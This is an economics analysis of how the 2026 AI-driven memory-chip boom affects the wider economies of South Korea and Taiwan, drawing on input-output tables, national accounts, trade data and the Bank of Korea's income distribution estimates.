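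Taiwan's share of South Korea's memory-chip exports rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 28.6% in 2025, according to the BOK's map of manufacturing supply chains, described in 박 (2026), *AI가 바꾼 반도체 지도…韓 반도체 수출도 중국서 대만으로 이동*. Its share of all chip exports rose from 9.0% to 19.9%, or about $37 billion in 2025, while China's fell from 53.1% to 40.3%. Samsung and SK hynix send memory to Taiwan, where TSMC combines it with processors for Nvidia. Server makers in Taiwan and the United States then build the combined chips into data-centre equipment.

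An invented breakdown shows what this does to import content. Suppose a Taiwanese firm sells a server for $100, and the money ends up as follows:

| Who receives the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| American chip designer | $45 |
| South Korean memory maker | $10 |
| TSMC | $15 |
| Taiwanese parts makers | $15 |
| Foreign parts makers | $5 |
| The server firm | $10 |

Taiwanese companies receive $40, and the import content is 60%, even though the chip and the server were both made in Taiwan. The import content would be even higher after subtracting from that $40 what TSMC and the parts makers import.

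If the price of memory then doubles and the server firm passes the cost on, Taiwan's exports rise by 10% but its income does not rise, because the extra $10 goes to South Korea. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that the boom's effects on the terms of trade are sizeable and vary between countries. A rise in memory prices, for example, makes South Korea richer but is a cost to everyone who buys memory, including Taiwan.

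### Higher prices bring no new orders

The formula x = (I − A)⁻¹f works on quantities. In the two-industry economy, suppose chip exports rise from $100 to $200 because the price of chips has doubled. Other industries produce nothing more, because chip makers are making the same number of chips from the same materials. Putting the extra $100 into the formula with the old coefficients would wrongly give a $27.9 increase in their output. The coefficients have changed because chip makers now spend $7.50 on other domestic goods for every $100 of output, instead of $15.

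South Korea's 2024 table already contains a large effect of this kind. If chip makers used the same inputs per chip in 2023 and 2024 and paid the same for them, a rise of about 63% in chip prices would by itself lift value added from 18.9% to 50.3% of output. Cheaper materials and busier plants probably also raised the share. On the same assumptions, a further price rise of 163% would cut domestic orders per 100 won of chips from 20 won to about 8.

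This also affects how to read the BOK's finding that a quarter of the extra value added arose outside the exporting industries. If the bank multiplied the new export values by coefficients from before the price rise, that quarter includes value added from supplier orders that were never placed.

Tables at constant prices avoid the problem by separating changes in volume from changes in price. In June 2026 the BOK published a set for 2010, 2015 and 2020, all in 2020 prices. Growth in manufactured output for 2015 was 15.7% at constant prices but 12.5% at current prices, according to 뉴스토마토's *생산성 높아진 공산품, 가격은 하락…서비스 취업유발효과 26% 감소* (2026). Current-price figures understated the growth in volume then because prices were falling. In 2026 they greatly overstate it, and the constant-price tables can't correct them because they end in 2020.

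### How much of the 2026 boom is price

Higher prices seem to account for almost all of the growth in South Korea's chip exports in early 2026. Kim (2026), in *Semiconductor exports riding AI boom could lift South Korea's growth rate*, reported that chip exports were worth 153% more in January to May than a year earlier, and that the price index for chip exports was 163% higher in May. Because the two figures cover different periods, they don't establish whether export volume rose or fell. Volume fell slightly if prices were up 163% on average over the five months, but it probably grew if prices were still climbing in the spring, since the average rise would then have been smaller.

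Output data show the same pattern. In the second quarter, value added in chip-related industries was 260.7% higher at current prices than a year earlier, while their production was 4.9% above its long-run trend. In the 2017 memory boom, value added rose 34.5%. The gain to national income grew, with real GDI exceeding real GDP by 55.1 trillion won in the second quarter, up from 38.7 trillion in the first, according to KDI's *Economic Bulletin* (2026).

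The best single estimate of the split between prices and real growth comes from the National Assembly Budget Office, which advises South Korea's parliament on public finances. In June 2026 it calculated that the chip cycle would add 0.8 percentage points to the year's real GDP growth and 6.6 points to nominal growth if the rise in export prices and volumes continued until December. The 5.8-point difference comes from prices, which therefore account for nearly nine-tenths of the chip cycle's effect on nominal GDP.

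The Budget Office had some reason to assume that the boom would last, because chip makers now sell more of their output under contracts that run for one to three years or longer, and customers order high-bandwidth memory to their own designs before production starts. But the 6.6 points already look too low, since nominal GDP in the third quarter was 29.7% higher than a year earlier.

The 0.8 points are not an estimate of spillover, because they include the growth of the chip industry itself.

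Kim Hyun-tae of the Korea Institute of Finance directly estimated how chip production affects other industries. He found that when chip production rises another percentage point above its trend, other manufacturing rises by 0.13 points a quarter later and by 0.12 points after two quarters. He found no clear effect on services. Chip production was 4.9% above trend in the second quarter, which on those estimates would lift other manufacturing by about 0.6% in the third. Other manufacturing and services were each 0.1% below trend in the second quarter, so any help from earlier chip production was too small to outweigh whatever was holding them back.

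A price rise eventually affects real GDP through the weights that statisticians use. South Korea weights each industry's volume growth by its share of the previous year's nominal GDP, so the much larger share of electronics in 2026 will give the industry's volume growth more weight in 2027. That is one reason the BOK raised its 2027 growth forecast so sharply, according to *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑* (홍, 2026).

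The BOK rejects the idea that this is a statistical illusion, and it has a point, because chips are now worth more to buyers and extra chips should count for more. But suppliers get the same orders whatever weight statisticians give chips. The rest of the economy can gain from higher prices only through income, and the BOK expects companies to keep most of that income at first, according to 홍 (2026), in *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*.

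### What a headline total includes: Kumamoto

The large totals that governments and banks quote when a chip plant opens also come from input–output tables. A well-known estimate puts the economic effects of the chip industry in Kumamoto, a prefecture in southern Japan, at about 11.2 trillion yen. TSMC began production at its first Japanese plant there in late 2024. The prefecture's GDP was about 6.4 trillion yen in 2021, so the estimate makes it sound as if the plants will nearly triple the local economy.

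宮中 and 佐藤, who work for a local research institute and a local banking group, describe the method in *熊本県経済における半導体関連産業集積の影響*. They collected companies' investment plans, guessed the undisclosed ones from details such as the size of the site, and converted investment into annual output. They then ran the results through the prefecture's input–output table for 2015, six years before TSMC chose Kumamoto.

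Several things make the total larger than it first appears:

- It covers ten years, from 2022 to 2031, while the 6.4 trillion yen is for one year.
- It measures output, which counts parts again at each stage. The value added is 5.6 trillion yen.
- It includes Sony, Mitsubishi Electric and other companies as well as TSMC.
- It includes the plants' own production, along with the building work and machinery, which end when the plants are finished.

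Spread over ten years, 5.6 trillion yen of value added is about 9% of the prefecture's 2021 GDP per year, which is still a very large effect for one industry. The estimate is 0.82 trillion yen a year, or about 13%, from 2030, when every plant is running.

The chip plants in Kumamoto buy very little from local suppliers. 宮中 and 佐藤 expect the plants to produce about 1.6 trillion yen a year, with a total effect of 1.69 trillion. If that total includes the plants' own output, as such totals normally do, other firms in Kumamoto produce only about 0.09 trillion yen more, or 6 yen for every 100 yen of chips. The prefecture makes a relatively small share of the manufactured goods it uses, so most orders go to suppliers elsewhere.

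Local firms may be able to win more of the orders with help. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *半導体製造拠点の立地による地域経済への効果* cites an estimate that support for firms in key fields would raise the chip industry's demand for materials from within Kumamoto to 165 billion yen, up from 87 billion. It also describes a display factory that opened in Mie prefecture in 2004. Few local companies could meet the factory's technical standards, and it bought less from them than officials had expected.

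The Cabinet Office report also includes a rare test of the input–output method. The consultancy EY estimated the effects of the same group of subsidised chip plants in three ways for Japan's trade ministry, and two of these covered value added. The input–output method gave 4.2 trillion yen of value added and about 460,000 jobs, counting each year of work separately. A general-equilibrium model, which allows for shortages of workers and limits on household budgets, gave 2.3 to 3.1 trillion yen and 100,000 to 120,000 jobs. Between a quarter and nearly half of the value added in the input–output estimate therefore depended on ignoring these limits.

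## National statistics: output and spending outside the chip industry

Input–output tables show where chip makers send their orders, but not whether cafés near the plants are busier or steel mills quieter. National accounts cover the whole economy, so any large effect of the boom outside chips must appear somewhere in the quarterly figures, however it spread. But those figures also reflect a war, a trade dispute and, in South Korea, a construction slump.

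Statisticians break GDP down by who spends the money and by which industry earns it. Both methods give the same total, but the spending breakdown can mislead in a country that imports a lot of machinery. When TSMC buys a $200 million machine from the Netherlands, investment and imports both rise by $200 million, and GDP does not change.

### Taiwan by spending

The 2026 column below comes from the DGBAS release of 27 November, which 黃 (2026) summarised in *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*. The 2025 column is the agency's first estimate from October 2025, as 張 (2025) reported it for the news site 鉅亨網. Part of the split between net exports and domestic spending was calculated by subtraction.

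| Taiwan, change on a year earlier | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 7.64% | 14.39% |
| Points from exports minus imports | 7.21 | 4.84 |
| Points from spending at home | 0.43 | 9.55 |
| Household consumption | 0.92% | 5.5% |
| Investment, including stocks of goods | −0.04% | 26.74% |
| Exports of goods and services | 30.64% | 21.65% |

Net exports accounted for almost all of Taiwan's growth in 2025. In 2026 two-thirds of growth came from domestic spending, and the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taipei think tank, cited domestic demand as well as exports as a support for growth, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan economic growth in 2026 to be highest in 39 years* (2026).

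Much of that domestic spending went to imports, however. Investment supplied 6.41 of the 9.55 points, and imports of capital equipment rose by 58.72% in Taiwan dollars. Imported equipment raises the investment figure and lowers the net export figure by the same amount. The shift between the two rows is therefore weak evidence of how much more work Taiwanese firms outside the chip industry are getting.

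Household consumption is a better guide. Taiwan's central bank gives it a weight of about 43% of GDP in its June forecast, so 5.5% consumption growth contributes about 2.4 of the 14.39 percentage points of GDP growth. The 2026 growth rate is also measured against a weak 2025, when shoppers were holding back, especially on cars. Over the two years, consumption grew by about 3.2% a year and GDP by about 11% a year.

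Some of the extra spending also went abroad. Taiwanese people's spending at home rose by 4.85% and their spending abroad by 15.54%. Since total spending rose by 5.5%, about a sixth of the increase must have gone to foreign hotels, shops and airlines.

### Taiwan by industry

| Taiwan, real growth, Q3 2026 | On a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 21.77% |
| Manufacturing | 21.39% |
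| Finance and insurance | 18.96% |
| Construction | 4.32% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.49% |

Wholesale, retail and finance appear to have grown as strongly as manufacturing, but much of that growth seems tied to chips and servers. Wholesale and retail grew by 21.77%, probably because wholesalers handled far more chips, memory and server parts. Shoppers can't have caused growth that large, since domestic household spending grew by less than 5%. Securities firms' revenue rose by 76.79% because people traded shares heavily, and many of those shares were in chip and server companies.

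Both count as spillover, but of a narrow kind that would shrink quickly if chip sales or share trading did.

Manufacturing is about 35% of Taiwan's GDP, wholesale and retail about 15%, and finance about 7%. With those weights, the three sectors contributed about 12.1 of the 14.39 points of growth. The remaining 43% of the economy, which includes construction, restaurants, transport, health care, housing and government, contributed 2.3 points, so it grew by roughly 5%. If manufacturing's share is really 38%, that estimate falls to about 4%.

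Growth of 4 or 5% in such industries is healthy for a rich country. Restaurants and hotels, where bonus money should show up early, did far worse. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, which estimates 2026 GDP growth at 12.34%, also finds that the gains are concentrated among AI suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026).

### South Korea by spending

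The levels in KDI's September bulletin, in trillions of won at 2020 prices, allow the same exercise for the first half of the year.

| South Korea | H1 2025 | H1 2026 | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private consumption | 548.7 | 562.9 | +14.2 | 2.6% |
| Investment in equipment | 108.6 | 114.4 | +5.8 | 5.3% |
| Investment in construction | 128.5 | 126.4 | −2.1 | −1.6% |
| Exports | 464.6 | 512.7 | +48.1 | 10.4% |
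| Imports | 394.4 | 423.5 | +29.1 | 7.4% |
| Real GDP | 1,131.1 | 1,173.5 | +42.4 | 3.7% |

Exports minus imports added 19.0 trillion won, a little under half of the growth. Consumption added a third. Government spending, research and software, and changes in inventories made up most of the rest.

Construction investment fell by 28.5 trillion won in 2025, more than the 26.2 trillion by which GDP rose. The fall took about 1.2 points off growth that year, but construction took only about 0.2 points off growth in the first half of 2026. Total growth rose from 1.1% to 3.7% between the two periods, so about one point of the 2.6-point improvement came from the smaller drag from construction, and chips don't explain the whole acceleration. New chip plants may have helped builders, but the amount of building work completed was still 4.6% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier. Orders were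 22.3% higher, which is a better sign for 2027.

Consumption growth of 2.6% also looks good after 1.3% in 2024 and 1.5% in 2025. Its timing fits the chip boom badly:

| South Korea, change on a year earlier | Q1 2025 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q1 2026 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDI | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Private consumption | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

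Most of the pick-up happened in 2025, when the government was handing out vouchers. Consumption growth hardly changed when national income rose sharply in 2026. This is consistent with KDI's near-zero estimate for 2026, though that estimate does not rule out a delayed effect.

### South Korea by industry

In the newest accounts, South Korea's GDP was 1.1% higher in the third quarter than in the second. A Bank of Korea official said that computers, electronics and optical equipment contributed 0.6 percentage points of that growth (배 (2026), in *소비 부진 속 '반도체'가 끌었다⋯명목 GDP 29.7%↑, 47년 만에 최고 [종합]*), which leaves about 0.5 points from the rest of the economy. IT manufacturing was about 9% of the economy in 2025, so the other 91% grew by roughly 0.55% in the quarter, or a bit over 2% a year if it kept up that pace.

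That is an ordinary rate for South Korea, and it hides wide differences:

| South Korea, Q3 2026 | Change on Q2 |
|---|---|
| Electronics and IT manufacturing | +5.1% |
| Other manufacturing | +1.5% |
| Construction | +3.3% |
| All services | 0.0% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | −0.5% |
| Hotels and restaurants | −2.2% |
| Finance and insurance | −4.4% |

Other manufacturing grew surprisingly fast. The 1.5% rise that 임 reported is more than twice what chip production would explain on Kim Hyun-tae's estimates in the previous section. Machinery was among the industries that grew in the BOK's first estimate in October, and domestic machinery orders had risen by 19.5% year on year in the second quarter and by 52.1% in June. Chip plants probably placed some of those orders.

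Construction grew because of civil engineering, such as roads and railways, whereas a chip plant counts mostly as a building. The government also contributed 0.8 points of the quarter's 1.0% GDP growth on the October estimate, and the private sector 0.2, according to 홍 (2026), in *반도체 호조에 3분기 경제성장률 1.0% '깜짝 성장'*. In the previous quarter, the private sector contributed 1.1 points and the government −0.5. The private sector contributed far more over the two quarters together, so either quarter alone is misleading.

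### Shops and household budgets in South Korea

Retail sales rose by 3.2% in the first quarter and 2.4% in the second from a year earlier. They had risen by 0.3% in 2025 and fallen by 1.9% in 2024. June was the strongest month, at 4.2%, after car sales jumped.

Department stores sold 13.3% more in June than a year earlier, while large discount stores sold 9.6% less. Department stores outperformed discount stores on this measure in every month from March to July. This pattern is consistent with K-shaped growth, in which some households or industries rise while others stagnate or fall, but it may have other causes. The number of Chinese tourists, who like department stores, was up 33.6% in June, and discount stores have been losing customers to online shops for years.

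Private consumption fell in the third quarter, as households bought fewer cars and appliances and spent less on restaurants and financial services. In the household survey for the same quarter, average disposable income (what remains after taxes, interest and other compulsory payments) was 1.7% lower than a year earlier, even before adjusting for inflation, 김 reported.

The 2025 vouchers explain a good part of this. In the survey, monthly income per household rose by about 43,000 won, but deductions rose by about 116,000 won, so disposable income fell by roughly 74,000 won. Transfers, mostly from the state, fell by about 78,000 won. Without that drop, disposable income would have been about the same in won and, because prices rose, lower in real terms. The vouchers therefore explain the fall in won, but not why disposable income did not grow in a year when exporters were earning record sums.

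Deductions rose partly because interest payments increased 11.0% and payments to other households increased 30.0%. The autumn holiday fell in September in 2026 but in October in 2025, which probably moved some family gifts into the quarter. Household income rose 1.9% after inflation in the national accounts, which measure it differently. Neither measure of household income shows growth close to the 18.7% rise in national income.

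### Shares: the rise and the fall

Rising share prices can lift spending by making shareholders feel richer, which economists call a wealth effect. They also lift GDP through brokers' fees, which count as output in finance and, when households pay them, as consumption. If a dentist in Taipei trades twice as often, both figures rise even if the dentist buys nothing else.

The mechanical effect is clearly large in Taiwan. DGBAS lists busy financial trading among the reasons for consumption growth, along with company profits and the job market. Taiwan's central bank found that bank lending linked to the stock market grew by NT$1.87 trillion between June 2024 and May 2026, while lending to manufacturers grew by NT$1.02 trillion. Restaurant growth of 1.49% does not suggest that shareholders spent heavily on eating out in Taiwan, but the 15.54% rise in spending abroad may mean that they spent more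 overseas.

South Korean share prices soared in June and fell in July, and by late November newspapers were writing of a rout, according to Xinhua. The 4.4% drop in finance in the third quarter is the mechanical effect in reverse. Some of the fall in consumption must come from the same effect, because households spent less on financial services.

The evidence for a wealth effect is weaker. Consumption of cars and appliances fell along with share prices, but rising interest rates and the end of voucher money could also explain the drop. Card payments stayed weak in October and November, and the BOK is waiting to see the effect of dividends before drawing conclusions. If the wealth effect is strong, the autumn's stock losses should reduce spending well into 2027, when the bank expects bonuses to raise it.

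### Weakness that began before the boom

Dutch disease is one possible reason the rest of the economy is not doing better. A good place to start is the date when the other industries became weak.

Taiwan's central bank calculated the real value added of electronics and of all other manufacturing, which it calls traditional manufacturing, in three countries. The figures are indexed so that 2017 equals 100.

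| | Electronics, 2024 | Traditional manufacturing, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 182.5 | 105.6 |
| South Korea | 165.1 | 100.1 |
| Japan | 124.6 | 95.2 |

Japan is the closest of these countries to one without the chip boom. Its electronics industry grew much more slowly than Taiwan's or South Korea's, but its traditional manufacturers did worse. If the chip boom were the main cause of weakness in traditional manufacturing, Japan's traditional manufacturers should have done best.

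The timing also fits poorly with the idea that electronics took workers from traditional manufacturing. South Korea's traditional output had already fallen to 92.9 by 2020, then rose in each of the next four years while electronics was booming. In Taiwan, both kinds of manufacturing fell in 2023 and rose in 2024, which looks more like swings in world demand.

The mix of industries differs between countries, and these figures stop in 2024, before memory prices jumped. The 2026 boom therefore cannot have caused the original weakness. A squeeze that began in 2025 or 2026 would add to it.

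Taiwan's central bank used this comparison in its written report to a July 2026 parliamentary committee hearing on the K-shaped economy, *「面對K型經濟問題，行政部門如何引導經濟成果均衡分配於全體勞工，並維繫非半導體產業發展動能」公聽會書面報告* (2026). It argued that Chinese dumping and American tariffs, which hit all three countries, had caused the split, and that Taiwan had coped relatively well. The second claim depends on the starting year. Taiwan's traditional output grew by 5.6% from 2017 to 2024 but fell by 6% from its 2021 peak. The choice of starting year also affects whether the figures support the view that AI has hidden an industrial decline.

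### Has the chip boom pushed up the currency?

Dutch disease usually works through a stronger currency, but the Taiwan dollar has weakened, which makes it easier to export goods such as lathes and plastics. In May 2026 import prices were 17.21% higher than a year earlier in US dollars and 22.33% higher in Taiwan dollars. Both figures cover the same goods, so the Taiwan dollar must have been about 4% weaker. It fell another 2% from July to 21 October as foreigners sold shares, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output* (2026).

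The reason the Taiwan dollar has not risen is disputed. In November 2025 *The Economist* argued that the central bank had held the currency down for years, which reduced shoppers' purchasing power, pushed up house prices and put financial stability at risk. It called the result "Formosan flu". It used its Big Mac index, which compares the price of the same hamburger in different countries. The central bank replied that financial flows affect the exchange rate much more than trade does, and that the price of one hamburger cannot show whether a currency is undervalued.

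If *The Economist* is right, Taiwan has been holding down its currency to help exporters, which Corden called exchange rate protection, and its traditional exporters have struggled despite the help. If the bank is right, the market never pushed the currency up. Either way, a strong currency can't be what is hurting these exporters. But under *The Economist*'s account, households still pay for the boom through more expensive imports.

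In South Korea the won strengthened in July, but one month settles little.

Corden and Neary's measure, the price of services relative to traded goods, shows a slight squeeze. In Taiwan, consumer prices rose by 2.30% for services and 0.69% for goods from January to May 2026. The gap was 1.6 percentage points, up from 1.0 in 2025. The boom may explain little of the gap, because Taiwan's government was holding down energy prices, which count as goods.

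### Workers, land, power and engineers

If chip makers were drawing many workers away from other industries, unemployment would be falling and factories would be short of workers. South Korea's unemployment rate was 2.6% in July, 0.2 points higher than a year earlier. Its factories used 73.0% of their capacity in the second quarter, barely more than the 72.6% of 2025. That leaves spare capacity, and in Corden and Neary's model the movement of workers does no harm when an economy has some. Total pay in South Korea did rise by 10.2% over the year to the third quarter, but that figure includes the chip makers' bonuses, and it would take statistics by industry to tell whether other employers had to match them.

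The national figures are nearly useless for judging whether the chip industry is squeezing other firms' access to land, power and engineers, so a squeeze could exist without appearing in them. South Korea's electricity, gas and water companies produced 3.7% more in the third quarter, but the accounts do not show whether a foundry waited two years for a power connection. New homes in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, were at record prices in early 2026 while the national average stood still. That hints at pressure on land in one place, but home prices do not measure the supply of factory sites. No quarterly table shows engineers moving from car-parts makers to chip makers.

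High chip prices could also hurt manufacturers that use chips by raising their costs. South Korea's exports of home appliances fell in July, while exports of chips, computers, ships, cosmetics and cars all grew. Higher memory prices may be one reason, since appliances contain memory, but appliance makers also face strong Chinese rivals.

### China, tariffs, oil and interest rates

China's exports grew 5.4% in 2025 despite American tariffs, and its trade surplus reached $1.18 trillion, 2.8 times the 2019 level. The US share of its exports fell from 14.6% to 10.3% in about a year. The shares going to Southeast Asia, Africa and Europe rose, while the combined share of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea stayed at 10.4%. A Taiwanese plastics maker therefore faces new Chinese competition mostly in markets such as Vietnam or Germany, and less at home.

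The damage is visible in the mix of Taiwan's exports. An industry's falling share can be harmless when total exports are growing fast, so the last column gives the growth in total exports at which each industry's sales would have stayed flat.

| Taiwan's exports | Share, April 2024 to March 2025 | Share, April 2025 to May 2026 | Break-even growth in total exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery and electrical equipment | 7.8% | 6.0% | 30% |
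| Chemicals | 3.7% | 2.5% | 48% |
| Base metals, including steel | 5.8% | 3.9% | 49% |
| Plastics and rubber | 3.9% | 2.5% | 56% |

Taiwan's total goods exports grew by 36.5% in the third quarter of 2025 and by 44.63% a year later. At these growth rates, machinery sales probably rose somewhat in dollars, while sales of steel, chemicals and plastics were flat or fell. Petrochemicals began declining much earlier. Mineral, chemical and plastic products made up 21.2% of exports in 2011, 14.4% in 2022 and 6.5% in the first five months of 2026. About half of that decline came before the AI boom.

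American tariffs have hurt these industries too. In September 2025 the central bank said the tariffs had widened the gap between electronics and other industries. Yet Taiwan's share of American imports rose slightly after the tariffs, by 0.4 percentage points in machinery and 0.6 in steel, because China's share fell so much. South Korea's share fell by 0.2 points in machinery and 0.1 in steel, and did not change in cars. Exporters have therefore lost some sales and profit margin to the tariffs, but few of their American customers have switched suppliers.

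Tariff pressure has also eased. A trade deal in January 2026 cut the US tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, the same rate as Japan's and South Korea's, according to Cathay's *台美達成貿易協議, 對等關稅降至15％* (2026). The bank expected only a limited effect on total exports, since Taiwan's traditional industries sell fairly little to the United States. In February the United States changed the legal basis for its tariffs, and average rates fell again. Separate duties on steel, aluminium and cars remain.

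The price of Brent crude rose from about $71 a barrel before the war in the Middle East to $138 on 7 April, then fell to $80 by 17 June. Higher oil prices hit plastics and chemicals hardest, since oil is their raw material, but the rise came too late to explain a weakness that dates from 2021 in Taiwan and earlier in South Korea. The rise also helped to push up inflation. Between March and June, S&P Global raised its 2026 inflation forecast for South Korea from 2.13% to 3.08%.

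Higher inflation gave the BOK a reason to raise interest rates, from 2.50% in June to 3.25% in November. The increases explain part of the weak spending in South Korean shops. This explanation does not apply to Taiwan, where the central bank has been keeping credit plentiful and DGBAS expects inflation of 2.07%. But the rate rises may not be fully independent of the chip boom, because the BOK had also warned that the boom itself could cause inflation. To the extent that the boom led to the rate rises, it has raised mortgage costs for households outside the chip industry, even if no workers or money have moved between industries.

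Chinese competition is the most plausible main cause of the weakness in traditional manufacturing, because it affected all three countries and began before the boom. Tariffs made the weakness worse in 2025. Weak consumption in South Korea has more to do with interest rates, the end of the vouchers and falling share prices. There is little evidence so far of Dutch disease, which usually works through the currency, and the currency has not had that effect in Taiwan.

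### A machine-tool maker in Taichung

Taichung, in central Taiwan, is the centre of the country's machine-tool industry, which makes lathes, milling machines and their parts. It also has a large TSMC plant. If the chip boom is squeezing other manufacturers anywhere, the effect should be visible here, where both industries compete for the same engineers and land.

The machine-tool maker from the theory section sold a tool for $100, spent $60 on wages and $30 on imported parts, and kept $10. The next table changes one thing at a time. The sizes of the changes in wages, parts prices and Chinese prices are invented, but the currency and tariff changes are close to the real ones.

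| Change | Profit per tool |
|---|---|
| No change | $10.0 |
| Taiwan dollar 4% weaker | $12.3 |
| Imported parts 5% dearer | $8.5 |
| Wages 5% higher | $7.0 |
| Firm matches a 10% price cut by a Chinese rival | $0.0 |
| Firm absorbs a 15% American tariff | −$3.0 |

The chip boom would have to push this firm's wages about 17% above what they would otherwise have been to do as much harm as the Chinese price cut, and 22% above to do as much as the tariff. Those are very large increases for competition for staff to cause.

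The tariff row applies only to tools sold in the United States, while the Chinese rival competes in every market. If the firm sells a fifth of its output in the United States, its average loss is about $2.6 per tool, the same as from a wage rise of a little over 4%. Until January 2026 the firm was also at a disadvantage to Japanese makers, because their American customers paid a lower tariff.

A typical Taichung firm probably has more to fear from Chinese prices than from TSMC's wages. But a firm that loses the two engineers who design its control systems might lose a whole product line, and that loss would not appear in its accounts as higher wages. Other firms gain from having TSMC nearby. The central bank advises traditional manufacturers to join the electronics supply chain, and a lathe maker that learns to make parts for chip equipment would owe its growth to the boom. Telling these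 firms apart requires data on each of them, including who left and where they went.

### Why growth without chips is hard to interpret

Growth of 0.55% a quarter in South Korea and 4 to 5% a year in Taiwan already includes any effects, good or bad, that the boom had on other industries, so neither figure measures how fast these countries would have grown without AI. The same is true of the 5.9% growth in the theory section's example. In Taiwan, excluding wholesale trade and finance to measure the rest of the economy also removes the two largest spillovers in the accounts.

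Taiwan's central bank extended the 1998–2017 trend in real GDP to 2025. Actual GDP that year was NT$25.9 trillion, about 14% above the trend value of NT$22.8 trillion. But the gap opened in 2018, when Taiwanese firms began moving production home from China, and it grew during the pandemic, when people bought computers to work from home. The bank counts both as separate gains, and the trend comparison can't show how much of the NT$3.1 trillion gap came from them and how much came from AI.

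Growth can also be compared with earlier forecasts. In June 2026 the central bank expected exports to grow by 13.34% in the second half of the year and household consumption by 2.52%. In the third quarter exports grew by 21.65% and consumption by 5.5%. Because both beat the forecast by so much, it is reasonable to suspect that one contributed to the other. But a share-price boom could have raised consumption on its own, and this is only one quarter of data.

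## Income accounts: who received the money from chips

South Korea's national income rose much faster than household consumption in the first half of 2026, either because households received little of the extra money or because they saved it. Income accounts help distinguish these explanations by tracing money from the company that earned it to whoever ends up with it.

Statisticians first split a company's value added into pay and operating surplus, which is what the company has left before interest, dividends and profit tax. Taxes, dividends and interest then move money between companies, households, the government and foreigners, and each group can spend or save what it ends up with.

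The BOK traced the chip boom through both stages in a note of 29 November 2026, *반도체발 소득 개선의 분배 및 지출 파급경로* (roughly, "How income gains from chips are distributed and spent").

### How large the windfall is

The BOK expects the value added of South Korea's non-financial companies to reach about 2,392 trillion won in 2026. That is 576 trillion won above the trend of the past ten years (정, 2026, *한은 "반도체 초과 부가가치 576조..기업이 57%, 가계 몫은 7%*). The trend value is therefore about 1,816 trillion won.

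The BOK attributes the 576 trillion won of excess value added to the chip boom, but its calculation covers every company outside finance, so it combines the chip makers' gains with other companies' gains and losses. If builders and steel makers together fell 40 trillion won short of their own trend, the chip windfall would be 616 trillion won. The total therefore can't show whether the boom helped or hurt other companies. It also depends on the trend line used. A line 2% higher would cut the excess by 36 trillion won, or 6%.

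Company results support the link to chips. 홍 reported that listed companies' operating profits rose by 473.4 trillion won in the first three quarters of 2026 from a year earlier, and that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix accounted for 384.1 trillion, or 81%, of the increase. If the two chipmakers' profits rose at the same pace in the fourth quarter, their increase for the year would be about 512 trillion won, close to the 520 trillion of extra operating surplus in the BOK's note. The match is partly luck, because company results include factories abroad and the increase is measured from 2025 instead of from a trend.

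The other 89 trillion won went to the remaining listed companies. Some of it is probably spillover. KDI (2026) found in November that exports of electronic equipment, non-ferrous metals and steel, which data-centre builders need, had risen strongly.

The BOK expects the excess to grow again in 2027. If it instead stayed at 576 trillion won, South Korea's income would remain above its old trend, but chips would add little to that year's income growth.

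### From 576 trillion won to 41 trillion

| | Trillion won | Share of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Excess value added | 576 | 100% |
| **First stage** | | |
| Pay | 55 | 10% |
| Operating surplus | 520 | 90% |
| **After taxes, dividends and other payments** | | |
| Companies | 328 | 57% |
| Government | 177 | 31% |
| Households | 41 | 7% |
| Financial institutions and foreigners | 30 | 5% |

So little of the money goes to pay because companies are slow to change wages and staff numbers, while memory prices more than doubled within a year. The 55 trillion won is still a large sum, and it comes on top of normal wage growth.

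Households end up with 41 trillion won after tax, including dividends, according to 이데일리's *반도체 초호황으로 생긴 576조…가계 몫은 7% 뿐* (2026). This is less than 55 trillion won because chip workers earn high salaries and so pay a high rate of income tax on their bonuses.

The totals also limit how large the dividends can be. Suppose companies made all the payments to financial institutions and foreigners. They then paid the government and households 162 trillion won between them, and the split depends on the share of the extra income that households paid in tax and social contributions:

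| Share households paid (assumed) | Dividends to households | Tax from households | Tax from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 trillion | 18 trillion | 158 trillion |
| 40% | 13 trillion | 27 trillion | 149 trillion |
| 45% | 19 trillion | 33 trillion | 143 trillion |

In each case, companies kept at least 16 won for every won they paid households in dividends. Most of the government's share came from taxes on companies.

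Korean news reports disagree about the last 5% of the money. 정 wrote that it goes to financial institutions and abroad, whereas 홍 described it as money that will later become investment, public spending and consumption. 정's version makes more sense, because the other three groups received only 95%, so the rest must have gone to someone else.

The 41 trillion won averages about 1.9 million won ($1,300) for each of South Korea's roughly 22 million households, but it is distributed very unevenly. IT manufacturing employs 2.6% of the country's workers, according to Choi, and the BOK worries that the gains will go mainly to chip workers and investors.

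### What companies do with their part

Companies will spend 62 trillion of their 328 trillion won, or 19%, on physical investment this year and save the other 266 trillion as cash, deposits and other financial assets. Whether the boom spreads depends heavily on what they do with these savings.

In 2015 and 2016, cheap oil cut companies' costs and sharply raised their savings, but investment did not follow. The BOK blames the long slump after the global financial crisis, which gave companies little reason to expand. It thinks this time is different because demand for chips is growing and expected returns are high. South Korea also has three very large industrial projects planned.

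The BOK also compared listed companies and found that those with 10% more cash at the end of one year tended to invest 1.5 to 1.7% more in the next. In mid-2026 Samsung and SK hynix held twice as much cash as their 2015–2025 average. If the same relationship held for a doubling of cash, they would invest about 11 to 17% more, a much smaller increase than the rise in savings. The extra cash may not cause the extra investment, because a company that expects strong demand is likely both to save and to plan new plants.

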